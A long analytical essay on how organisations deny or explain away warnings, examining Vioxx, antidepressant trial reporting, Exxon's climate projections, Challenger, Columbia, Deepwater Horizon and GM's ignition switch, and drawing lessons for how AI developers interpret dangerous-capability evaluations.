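Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to find out whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in November 2000. The 8,076 patients, who had rheumatoid arthritis, took one of the two drugs and were followed for a median of nine months. Ulcers, bleeding and similar problems affected 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen, so the trial succeeded on its main question.

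The patients on Vioxx also had more heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues gave these only as percentages, 0.4% against 0.1%. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), later published the counts in *Expression of Concern* and disclosed that the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. According to a memo that lawyers subpoenaed, at least two of the article's authors had known about these three four and a half months before publication.

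| | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk with Vioxx | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the data sent to the journal | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| Heart attacks including the three left out | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the two drugs carried the same risk, 24 heart attacks would split at least 20 to 4 against Vioxx in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks, or naproxen was preventing them, or both. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen's protective effect.

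It was reasonable to consider whether naproxen had protected patients' hearts. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by making blood platelets less likely to clump together, and naproxen has a similar effect. The trial excluded people who needed aspirin, so nobody on Vioxx was supposed to have that protection. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a later review, points out that the trial also had no placebo group, which made the result inconclusive. The rate of death from cardiovascular causes was 0.2% on both drugs. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the data before an advisory committee in February 2001, the cardiologist Steven Nissen thought they suggested, at least in part, that naproxen was protective.

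But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 of the 20 heart attacks expected in its group, or 80%. A 2001 analysis of four aspirin trials found that aspirin prevented about 30%. If naproxen also prevented 30%, heart attacks would be about 1.4 times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. This figure falls just inside the confidence interval for the data sent to the journal, but outside the interval once the three missing heart attacks are included. The VIGOR team said in 2006 that the three cases did not change its conclusions, but they do change the result of this comparison. The comparison is rough because the aspirin trials enrolled different kinds of patients.

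People inside and outside Merck made several simple checks of the theory that naproxen protects the heart. In March 2000 Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist who worked on VIGOR, looked for earlier evidence that painkillers of this type have that effect. She found one relevant study, of a different drug, according to internal e-mails described in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021). An FDA reviewer, Shari Targum, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory. Mukherjee (2001), working with Nissen and another cardiologist, Eric Topol, compared the heart attack rate in VIGOR with the rate among people who had taken a placebo in the aspirin trials. They concluded that a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart was mandatory.

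Merck scientists and two academics pooled the company's trials and found no excess of clotting events compared with other painkillers. They took this as support for the naproxen theory. In August 2001 Briggs Morrison, a colleague at Merck, wrote that the company's analysis seemed "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

A decisive test needed a placebo group. Merck discussed a heart safety trial in 2000 but did not run one. According to Berman, people at the company feared that a trial would send the wrong signal about their confidence in Vioxx, and saw no "compelling marketing need". A placebo group was also difficult to arrange, because doctors cannot easily leave patients with arthritis on a placebo for years. The APPROVe trial avoided this problem because it tested whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, in people who did not need a painkiller.

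The APPROVe trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people. Those on Vioxx had 46 clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, and those on the placebo had 26, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The rates over three years were 3.6% and 2.0%, NEJM Clinician reports, and the difference emerged only in the second half of that period. Nobody in the comparison group was taking naproxen, so naproxen could not explain the difference. The dose of Vioxx was half that used in VIGOR. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, four and a half years after its research chief saw the VIGOR results. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, complained that the harm had come to light only "by happenstance", in a trial designed for something else.

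APPROVe did not rule out a protective effect from naproxen. Berman argues from a graph of heart attacks in VIGOR, which shows a running total that cannot fall, however well a drug protects people. The increase in the naproxen group over the course of the trial therefore does not support Berman's conclusion that naproxen had no protective effect.

### What Merck's e-mails add

In March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and that the way Vioxx worked had caused them, as the company had feared. In January 2001 he told Merck's chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference. Meanwhile, Merck issued a press release that confirmed Vioxx's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile".

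Other e-mails are more ambiguous than Berman allows. In 1997 Morrison warned that patients who took Vioxx without aspirin would have more blood clots, because nothing would block their COX-1, and that this would "kill" the drug. Berman treats the warning as early knowledge of the danger, but the naproxen theory predicts the same pattern for the same reason. Reicin's reply is harder to excuse, because she suggested keeping people at high risk of heart disease out of the trial so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

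The Vioxx case shows some of the four signs of denial but not others. Merck staff had discussed the biology behind the naproxen explanation for years, so it was not an afterthought. Nobody changed a criterion, because the trial's design had not specified a separate analysis of heart attacks. But staff did treat welcome and unwelcome results differently in the VIGOR article. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx, so a fivefold increase on Vioxx appeared as a relative risk of 0.2 on naproxen.

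Merck's failure to check its explanation matters most. Its staff knew that the question was open, and Vioxx was earning the company more than $2.5 billion a year. Merck did tell researchers in its other trials that patients could now take low-dose aspirin, which shows that it took the possibility of a difference seriously. But it could not honestly tell doctors that the answer to the question was favourable while believing it was open, and doing so turned a defensible hypothesis into interpretive denial. An AI company would be in the same position if it explained a high score on a bioweapons test as an artefact of the test, did not check that explanation and then described the model as safe.

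### Counting two forms of denial in the same set of trials

Vioxx is famous because it went badly wrong, so we cannot use it to judge how common such behaviour is. Studies of antidepressants can give a rate, at least for that one class of drug. Companies must give the FDA the results of all their trials of a new drug in patients, whatever the outcome, so researchers can compare the trials in the agency's files with those published in medical journals.

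In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about them. The FDA had judged 36 of the trials negative or questionable. Companies and researchers left 22 of these unpublished and published 11 as if they were favourable, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The other three were published in agreement with the FDA's judgment. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

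| What happened to unfavourable trials | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Not published (literal denial) | 22 | 6 |
| Published as if favourable (interpretive denial) | 11 | 2 |
| Published as unfavourable | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 36 | 15 |

The update says 11% of the older unfavourable trials were reported accurately, which implies four trials rather than three. For unfavourable trials of the newer drugs, the figure was 47%. They were still much less likely to be reported accurately than favourable trials of those drugs, all 15 of which appeared accurately in journals. The improvement followed new rules requiring researchers to register trials and report their results, but the numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials of newer drugs tested a single product, vilazodone.

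*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials, shows how an unfavourable trial could become a favourable article. In ten cases, researchers changed the criterion by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or by replacing the primary outcome, the measure they had named in advance as the trial's main test, with a secondary one. AI developers could do the same by running several tests of a dangerous ability and presenting the most reassuring one as the most important.

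Some trials go unpublished for reasons other than denial. Journals prefer striking results, and researchers may not bother to write up a trial in which the drug did nothing. These reasons explain less well the 11 trials that became favourable in print, because someone had to write up those results as favourable. The companies had also told the FDA about all these trials, so they misled doctors and patients, who read the journals, more than they misled the regulator.

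The published articles misled readers moderately. For the newer drugs, they made the benefit look about a fifth larger than it did in the FDA's data. The studies covered only whether the drugs worked, not their side effects, so the rates may not apply to findings of danger.

### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's scientists published much of their climate research, so the company's executives were contradicting findings that anyone could read. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers, and found 16 projections of global temperature dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues. The other four were outside projections that Exxon's scientists had copied into their reports.

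Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were consistent with the observed warming, or ten of 12 (83%) when they counted each graph or table once instead of each scenario. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 academic and government projections from the period.

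In public, the company's leaders spoke as if nobody could make such forecasts. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 internal memo had recommended that the company emphasize the uncertainty in the science.

A forecast can be right by luck, so the uncertainty scientists stated at the time is better evidence of what they knew than the forecast's later accuracy. The company's projections had an uncertainty of about 21%, close to the 16% in academic projections, and they ruled out that burning fossil fuels would cause no warming. The median estimate from company scientists was that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change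 announced that it had detected a human influence on climate.

ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*). He also told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed.

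This is a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid its science. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, and a company keeping pace with the field would probably get results close to those of academics. But it does not answer well the charge that the company's public statements contradicted that science. If the company's view had developed along with the science, its public doubts should have shrunk as the evidence grew, yet Tillerson was still questioning the main causes of climate change in 2013. ExxonMobil's own scientists had published new projections in 1997 and 2003, before and after Raymond's remark about speculation.

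Raymond's dismissal of the projections as speculation in 1999 was literal denial. In 2005 he accepted that the climate varied but pointed to sunspots and the wobble of the Earth, which was interpretive denial. The documents do not establish what he privately believed. Exxon circulated a briefing containing a projection of future warming to many of its managers in 1982, but that was 17 years before the speculation remark, and Raymond may have distrusted the company's scientists or never read their work.

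### Accepting the science in a Norwegian village

Implicatory denial is hard to find in archives, because people rarely write memos about a duty they have decided not to think about. Kari Norgaard looked for it through fieldwork in a rural community in western Norway, which she called Bygdaby, during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. *Living in Denial* reports that the first snow came two months late, ice fishing was impossible and the ski industry had to spend heavily on artificial snow. Newspapers explicitly linked the weather to global warming, yet residents did not write to the papers about it or put pressure on politicians.

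The people Norgaard interviewed knew about climate change and believed it was happening. *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing* quotes a woman who often felt afraid when she thought about melting ice and floods, but who said that the subject did not enter her everyday life. A teacher told Norgaard, "We live in one way, and we think in another." Norgaard called this a "double reality", in which people kept what they knew about the climate apart from their daily routines. In the University of Sydney's *Implicatory denial* (2017), she later described the pattern as implicatory denial.

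Her explanation is partly emotional and partly social. In *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, she reports that thinking about climate change made residents feel afraid, helpless and guilty, and threatened their sense of who they were. People also learn from those around them which subjects deserve attention and which to ignore, and Norway's prosperity depends on oil. Dread also drives denial in Bénabou's model, but the residents of Bygdaby still believed in climate change and ignored only its implications.

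More charitably, the residents may have been realistic. One household's emissions make no measurable difference to the climate, and a student in the village imagined her neighbours thinking that they could do nothing about it. Cohen criticized only people who know what to do and have the means to do it. Some residents may also have exaggerated their concern to a visiting sociologist, since they lost nothing by doing so. If so, there was less of a gap between their concern and their behaviour for Norgaard to explain. She studied one community, and another observer might have described its silence differently.

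The charitable reading is harder to apply to an AI company, because a release committee can delay a model, whereas a villager cannot stop global warming. Norgaard's method might transfer better than her findings, since an observer at a committee's meetings could notice that everyone accepts a worrying result but nobody asks what to do about it. The minutes would probably not record this.

### How litigation and hindsight distort the record

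The Vioxx e-mails and most of the tobacco documents are public because people sued. Lawyers for injured customers search a company's files for damaging sentences, which journalists and historians later quote. Morrison's e-mail about clots reads differently when his reason is included. If a colleague sent a reassuring message that same week, it was unlikely to be quoted.

Selective quotation is easier to check in a larger archive. Settlements in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages, which historians can search for counterexamples. Supran and colleagues used every relevant internal document they knew of, from collections held by ExxonMobil, journalists and a campaigning research group, but they could not use what the company has never released. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. This is a reason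 to examine closely which documents they had, but it matters less for their comparison with temperature records, which anyone can repeat.

Litigation also determines which companies we learn about. Suppose 100 companies each get a worrying early result for a new drug, and at each one somebody writes an e-mail saying the danger is real. If only 20 of the drugs turn out to be harmful, lawsuits open the files on those 20, and every file contains an e-mail that looks like proof that the company knew. The other 80 companies have identical e-mails, written by people who were wrong, but nobody reads them. An alarmed e-mail therefore shows that someone took a danger seriously, which is weaker than showing that the company knew about it.

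Judging a decision only by the evidence available at the time can limit hindsight bias. By that standard, Merck's staff had no proof in 2000 that Vioxx caused heart attacks, and critics who say they knew go too far. But the figures they had were already incompatible with a confident public statement that the drug was safe for the heart, and would have been even if the later APPROVe trial had found no harm. Similarly, the sugar industry's decision to abandon an almost finished experiment looks questionable whether or not sugar causes cancer.

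The antidepressant studies suffer least from these problems. The FDA's files contained trials with both good and bad results, and its reviewers had judged those trials before anyone compared the files with the journals. Nobody outside the AI companies has a similar list of all the tests the companies have run. An outsider who discovers that a developer left an alarming result out of a system card cannot tell how many tests the developer ran or how many other alarming results it left out.

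## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia, Deepwater Horizon and General Motors

An official inquiry can question the people who handled a warning and read many more of an organisation's records than the passages that helped a plaintiff. Its report may therefore show where the warning stopped being passed on and how people explained it away. The inquiries into the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon blowout and a faulty General Motors car part are detailed enough for readers to trace this step by step.

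### Challenger and the seals that were not supposed to burn

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

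On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned one of the O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight. After more rings burned in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the damage could reach 0.090 inches at most. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Managers treated the difference, about 5%, as a margin of safety and continued the flights.

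This was not obviously reckless, because engineers often learn about a new machine by measuring unexpected wear and working out how much the machine can stand. But the calculated maximum was also a prediction, and in April 1985 erosion exceeded it. A ring in the rocket's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, though gas burned it too. NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, imposed a "launch constraint" meant to keep the problem under review until someone solved it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then waived the constraint six times in a row.

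Mulloy attributed the ring's failure to a fault that a low-pressure leak test had missed because putty in the joint hid it. He thought a test at higher pressure would catch such faults in future. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

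Less and less of this reached senior officials. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past a ring. The version shown at the top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature. That December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. He told the commission he did so because he had been asked to.

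### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Witnesses told the Presidential Commission that on a conference call that evening, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

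Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved this, because damaged joints had held on earlier flights.

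The engineers had better evidence than they presented. During the call, people compared the temperatures of flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. A pattern appears only when flights without damage are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. An AI company would make the same mistake if it looked for the cause of a model's misbehaviour only in the test runs where the model misbehaved.

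The engineers who raised the alarm had changed the launch criterion, which is one of the four signs of denial, so Mulloy's complaint about a new rule deserves consideration. But they were responding to a forecast colder than any previous launch. Managers had repeatedly relaxed their own criterion because the damage kept growing, from no damage to a calculated maximum and then beyond it. Treating that damage as an acceptable risk was interpretive denial. Managers had also demanded a kind of proof from the engineers that nobody had required of the case for flying. Nobody plotted all the flights or took up Thiokol's suggestion, made earlier that evening, to wait until the afternoon.

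Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, then did not tell the two more senior officials responsible for the launch that Thiokol had objected, which was an instance of literal denial. Mulloy testified that his level of management had resolved the matter and that no rule required him to pass it on.

### Was it a mistake or a gamble?

Many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to schedule. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, says that, in the commission's view, managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) rejects the idea that the launch was a calculated gamble. After studying interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents, she concluded that it was a mistake rather than misconduct.

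Normalization of deviance, as she calls it, began years earlier. Whenever engineers found damage, they first treated it as an increased risk, then analysed it and redefined it as acceptable. Each decision became the starting point for the next. Most early flights had no damage, so the incidents looked unrelated. Staff were also under pressure to control costs, keep to the schedule and follow procedure, and they felt reassured that they were right because they had followed every procedure.

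Structural secrecy, her other main idea, means that the way an organisation divides its work can hide a problem without anyone intending it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on what each specialist group told them about its own parts. Something similar happened on the night of the call, while Thiokol's staff talked with their line on mute. People at the two NASA sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers were unaware that the people at NASA expected them to stop the launch.

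The case for schedule pressure is still strong. Mulloy admitted saying something about having to wait until April to launch, and the commission found that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan accepts that the pressure was real, but thinks it shaped what people considered reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. The two accounts are hard to separate because both predict a launch, but they differ over what people expected to happen. Vaughan reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the rings, not a catastrophe. This supports her account, though it is stronger evidence about the engineers than about the managers who overruled them.

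Her claim that nobody broke a rule is more doubtful. The commission found that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that Marshall had not done so. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told the commission that he had not said so to the right people.

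Normalization therefore explains the years up to early 1985 better than the final night, when managers overrode a clear objection from experts. Structural secrecy explains why the most senior officials did not know about the objection, but not why Mulloy, who had heard it, said nothing to them. He can be partly responsible for that silence without having intended harm. The distinction matters for prevention because the threat of punishment may deter someone who knows they are gambling, but has much less effect on someone who thinks they are following the rules.

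### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and again all seven people on board died. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated the accident. In a chapter in a NASA volume (2006), she explains that the shuttle's designers had always expected to replace damaged heat tiles between flights, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight, engineers classed it as a maintenance problem. Over the following years, engineers did not write a series of worried memos about the foam as they had about the O-rings.

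Some engineers worried about the strike while Columbia was in orbit. NASA engineers and managers made three requests for images of the wing, and the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reports. Mission managers called the strike a "turnaround" issue, meaning one for repair crews to handle between flights, and did not pursue the images.

This was interpretive denial, but not all four signs are present, because the explanation was more than 20 years old and nobody had changed the criterion to suit this flight. The missing check is the clearest sign, since taking pictures would have been a small burden compared with losing a shuttle. Managers needed to know how bad the damage was before they could judge whether a repair or rescue was worth attempting. This weakens the best defence of their decision, which is that pictures are useless if nobody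 can mend the wing, though Quality Magazine notes that it was by no means certain that anything could have been done. Their decision not to look resembles that of participants in the wiggle-room experiments who chose not to click a free button.

Columbia supports Vaughan's account in one respect. NASA had made changes after Challenger, but 17 years later the pattern recurred with a different fault. Schedule pressure, which could also recur, explains this more easily than the failings of a few individuals. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described that pressure as intense. One of management's goals at the time was to complete a section of the International Space Station. The board concluded that management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

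### Deepwater Horizon and the two pipes

Challenger's managers had years to get used to burned O-rings, but the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon explained away a failed safety test in about three hours. On 20 April 2010 they were preparing to leave BP's Macondo well, in the Gulf of Mexico, so that another rig could later bring it into production. Heavy drilling mud had helped to hold back the oil and gas, and the crew were about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. New cement at the bottom of the well would then have to keep the oil and gas out.

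A negative-pressure test checks whether the cement in a well will hold when the pressure inside drops. The crew lower the pressure and close the well. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out. A rise in pressure means something is probably leaking in. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reconstructed the readings from the rig's test.

| Where the crew measured | Lowest pressure they reached | What happened next |
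|---|---|---|
| Drill pipe, first attempt | 266 psi | Rose to 1,262 psi |
| Drill pipe, second attempt | 0 psi | Rose to at least 773 psi |
| Drill pipe, third attempt | 0 psi | Rose to 1,400 psi |
| Kill line | 0 psi | No flow for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi |

The kill line is a narrower pipe that runs from the rig down to the top of the well. During the test, the kill line and the drill pipe should have connected to the same space below a closed rubber seal, so they should have shown the same pressure if both were clear and held the same fluid. Readings of 1,400 psi on the drill pipe and zero on the kill line meant that the crew did not yet understand what they were measuring.

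The zero reading was less trustworthy than the recurring pressure, because a blocked pipe can show zero even when the well is leaking, but pressure that keeps returning must have a source. The commission thought that spacer, a thick fluid the crew had pumped in to separate the mud from the seawater, might have clogged the kill line. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* also considered the possibility that spacer had entered the line. The pressure data showed that oil and gas were entering the well, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*.

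The men on the rig settled on another explanation, which they called the "bladder effect". Heavy mud above the rubber seal was supposedly pressing down on it and squeezing the fluid below. But the crew had already released the pressure to zero twice, and it had come back both times, the second time to 1,400 psi. A squeezed bladder should lose its pressure once the fluid is let out. Experts who spoke to the commission later dismissed the theory. At 8 p.m. the BP supervisors declared the test a success. Less than two hours later the well blew out, killing 11 people.

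### Why the crew believed it

The surviving BP supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, said the theory came from Jason Anderson, an experienced member of the drilling crew. Anderson died in the explosion, so nobody could ask him, and the two survivors had an interest in sharing the blame. BP's account also changed. A BP executive told congressional staff he believed the well had blown moments after the second test. Emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010), drawing on a committee memo, recounts that BP's lawyers then said the crew had carried out further tests before deciding to proceed at 8 p.m.

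At least one of the supervisors seems to have meant what he said. Less than a week after the blowout, he told senior engineers, "I believe there is a bladder effect," though he also had a decision to defend. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary from the law firm of the commission's chief investigator, calls the explanations that the supervisors accepted "facially implausible", but that doesn't show he was insincere.

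The commission's report helps explain the mistake. BP, Transocean (the rig's owner) and the regulator all lacked a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. Nobody had formally trained the crew to do either, and no enforced rule required them to ask engineers on shore about confusing results. The crew apparently did not know how many reasons they had to doubt the cement. One supervisor had been convinced that something was wrong, but his shift ended before the decision. Those who remained may have taken each other's agreement as reassurance, as the students did in the smoke-filled room.

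Confidence in the cement still does not justify the decision. Suppose the crew thought there was only a 5% chance that it had failed. Suppose also that pressure returns 95% of the time when cement has failed, and 2% of the time when it is sound, because of an equipment fault. After seeing the pressure return, the crew should have raised their estimate of the chance of failure to about 71%.

They could also have pumped fluid through the kill line, which might have shown whether it was blocked. The rig cost BP roughly $1 million a day, so an hour's delay would have cost about $40,000. According to the commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), Vidrine did mention the readings to a BP engineer in Houston about an hour before the first explosion, but only after declaring the test a success. The engineer told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none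 on the kill line. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and the engineer did not pursue the matter.

Deepwater Horizon is the clearest case of interpretive denial among the four accidents. The explanation appeared after the result, and the crew did not carry out feasible checks of it. They also repeated the test after each bad reading and stopped at the first good one. The remaining sign, a changed criterion, is less certain. The crew switched from the drill pipe to the kill line, but there was an innocent reason, since BP had told the regulator that it would use the kill line. The crew had no written rule for what to do if the two lines gave different readings.

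AI developers face the same problem when two tests of one dangerous ability disagree. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, much as a gauge on a blocked pipe can read zero despite pressure behind the blockage. Averaging the two scores, or choosing the more comfortable one, does not show which explanation is correct. The developer first needs to find out whether the reassuring test could have detected the ability.

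Normalization of deviance explains little here, since the crew had no long history of accepting bad readings from this well. Pressure to finish is a more plausible explanation, because BP was paying for every extra day. Bartlit Beck also describes confusion after a reorganisation at BP, during which one manager asked in an e-mail, "What is my authority?" The National Academies traced the accident to the decision to proceed despite the results of several tests. The two supervisors made a bad decision, and BP had given them no procedure that might have prevented it. Prosecutors charged both with manslaughter but later dropped those charges.

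### General Motors and the "customer convenience" problem

Staff at General Motors (GM) first classified the warning as minor, and it kept that classification for years. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine on the road. The driver then lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM took 11 years to recall the roughly 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. By 2014 the company had linked at least 13 deaths to the fault.

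General Motors hired a former federal prosecutor to investigate the ignition switch defect in its Cobalt cars. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes staff who knew almost from the start that the cars could stall. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, a quality manager, Joseph Taylor, had experienced a stall while driving but, like his colleagues, considered it a matter of convenience rather than safety. Staff reasoned that a driver whose engine had stopped could still steer to the side of the road. They did not realise that turning off the ignition also turned off the airbags.

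A safety defect would have required urgent action, whereas staff could decide whether fixing an inconvenience was worth the cost. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* notes that the problem got far less attention because of this label. One of the committees that considered it included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that somebody would notice if a fault in one system affected another. GM had therefore set up a remedy for what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, but it still missed the connection with the airbags.

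Not knowing about the airbags looks more like ignorance than denial, but GM had good evidence that stalling was a safety defect even without that knowledge. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls. In 1976, GM had lost a court case that established loss of power on the road as a safety defect. Keeping the milder label was therefore interpretive denial by the company, even if some engineers had never heard of the case.

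The signs of denial are weaker at GM than on the Deepwater Horizon. People at GM widely believed that stalling was harmless before this fault appeared, and there is no evidence that anyone changed a criterion to accommodate it. However, the checks were poor. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park. Later models with a redesigned switch did not have the problem, but for years nobody at GM compared the old part with the new one.

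Meetings added another delay. Staff used the term "GM nod" for agreeing to a plan and then doing nothing, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In the "GM salute", they crossed their arms and pointed at other people. Valukas found that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but could not identify who had made the decisions, as Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports. This is implicatory denial, since everyone accepted that something needed doing and left it to someone else. Labelling the defect an inconvenience made that easier, because neglecting an inconvenience does not feel like endangering anyone.

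A critic who stresses individual responsibility could argue that blaming culture excuses the people who nodded. After the inquiry, 15 employees left GM and the company disciplined five more. GM said in a press release, carried by The Gentleman Racer, that the report had revealed no conspiracy or cover-up. Valukas was chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM, so this conclusion needs more outside support than his criticisms of the company do. The Center for Auto Safety complained that he had ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury that GM had reported to the regulator.

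### Warnings that came to nothing

All four inquiries followed a disaster, so the investigators knew which warning had mattered. Vaughan cautions against the "luxuries of retrospection", because people at the time saw many other signals, some of them weak or contradictory. Readers of a report see the important memo without the many others its recipient had received.

On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, gave NASA two reasons to wait besides the O-rings: ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. Neither caused the accident. If the O-rings had held and falling ice had destroyed the shuttle, the inquiry would have traced the ice warning through the organisation and might have mentioned the argument about the O-rings only briefly.

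Inquiries also miss bad decisions that end well. Suppose the chance of disaster on the cold morning of the Challenger launch was one in five. After the managers overruled the engineers, the shuttle would still have returned safely four times out of five, and nobody would have investigated the decision. The experiments on near misses suggest that the managers might then have been bolder the next time.

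The board that investigated Columbia openly looked only for faults. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that its chairman, Harold Gehman, said a report on all the good things NASA does would have been thicker. As with Vioxx, we therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often organisations are wrong to dismiss a warning. The same caution applies to the warnings before OpenAI's incident of July 2026.

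Hindsight can make the O-ring memos of 1985 look more decisive than they were. It distorts judgements of the negative-pressure test less, because the crew knew before they started that returning pressure would mean failure. An AI company can likewise limit the effect of hindsight on its own tests by writing down what each result will mean before anyone sees the score. It could also record every warning it dismisses, with the reason given at the time, and later count how many dismissals were right.

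## What AI developers' own evaluation reports show

Before AI developers test a model, they set thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks that partly define what a result will mean. In their system cards, they then report the scores and whether they judge that the model reached a threshold. They have to justify that judgment from the scores, and outsiders can check the argument without knowing what anyone at the company privately believed.

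### From a score to a verdict

Most tests of dangerous capabilities are better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. A model that cannot answer questions about growing viruses is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through growing one, so a low score is reassuring. A high score could mean that the model is dangerous or only that it is good at answering questions, so the developer then needs some other reason to call it safe.

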